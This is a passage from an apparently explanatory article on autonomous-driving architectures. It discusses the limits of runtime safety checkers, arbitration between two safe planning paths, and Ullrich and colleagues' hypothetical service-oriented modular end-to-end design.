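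The proof by Bansal and colleagues covers less than the name "safety layer" suggests. It assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, though the guarantee also holds for vehicles that are moving away. This makes it useful on a highway with separated directions, but it does not cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, and Bansal and colleagues describe crossing road users as an open problem. Stahl and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their systematic list of dangers is not guaranteed to be complete. A checker thus reduces the problem of rare situations to a smaller set of rules that people can read and criticise, but those rules leave out whatever their writers overlooked.

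Most checkers also do not test whether the car can reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters concentrate on collisions, road boundaries and whether a single manoeuvre is feasible. A robotaxi could pass all these checks while waiting behind a double-parked van for an hour. The framework therefore also tests whether a high-level command allows the car to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

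### Choosing between two safe paths

Arbitration becomes difficult when both paths are acceptable. Suppose a truck has stopped in the lane. The classical stack plans to stop behind it, and the reasoning stack plans to pass on the left. Each path is safe if the car follows it to the end. But if the arbitration layer chooses again every tenth of a second and the scores are close, the car might start to pass, then brake and stop halfway into the next lane. Checking each path separately would miss this danger because it comes from switching between them.

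One remedy is to commit to a choice, as *AutoAgent0* does. Once a recovery manoeuvre has passed the check, the system fixes it to positions on the road and continues with it instead of starting again at every control step. It interrupts the manoeuvre only if simpler checks along the way detect a hazard or show that the car has stopped making progress. The Supervisor avoids the problem differently. The car uses the emergency path only after a rejection, so it never has to choose between two good options, but it may stop when it could have driven on.

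The NVIDIA accounts describe arbitration but don't report how often the car switches or chooses badly. The strongest experimental evidence for adding a layer after the planner remains the refinement layer tested with VAD, which reduced collisions by less than half. A survey by Guan and colleagues lists runtime safety assurance among the open challenges of end-to-end driving.

### Ullrich's proposal for services that learn together

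A checker combines the two designs by placing one behind the other. Ullrich and colleagues propose merging them inside the driving system itself, in what they call a service-oriented modular end-to-end architecture. Unlike modular end-to-end models such as UniAD, this architecture would also change the connections between modules with the situation.

The design centres on a shared description of the context, which the system updates continuously. This description starts with outside information, such as a detailed map, messages from roadside equipment or instructions from a control room. The context then determines how much of the raw sensor data the car processes. For example, a car turning right at an empty intersection could skip much of this data. Next, the context sets the weight of each sensor, so that a camera counts for less in weather that impairs it. Each later stage adds its findings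 to the context.

Attention, the mechanism behind UniAD's queries, would determine which results go to which module. It would do the job of the orchestrator in a service-oriented system, but with learned weights instead of programmed connections. If the system became very uncertain, it could use a language model to interpret the scene.

The proposal would keep the service-oriented design's separate modules that already work well, along with their built-in expert knowledge and human-readable outputs. Modules could also continue to rate their own performance through quality vectors. The proposal would add two features of the end-to-end design, training for the final driving result and richer information between modules. Developers would build the modules individually and then train the connections across the whole chain.

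The architecture's designers call it hypothetical and present their diagram as a basis for discussion, not a solution. They report no working system, simulation or road test, so it is unknown whether the combination would drive better than UniAD or be easier to maintain than Autoware.

Some of the intended advantages may also conflict. Ullrich and colleagues note that attention between modules requires training the stack as a whole, so replacing a detector could mean retraining the connections around it. Contracts would be harder to write because the source of a module's input could change from moment to moment. The designers suggest building on Darmstadt's data-based interface definitions but leave open how this would work.

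A developer could still put a Simplex checker behind such a system, since the proof requires no assumptions about the planner. But the checker would need its own detector, because a mistake in the shared context could cause errors in every module in the chain.
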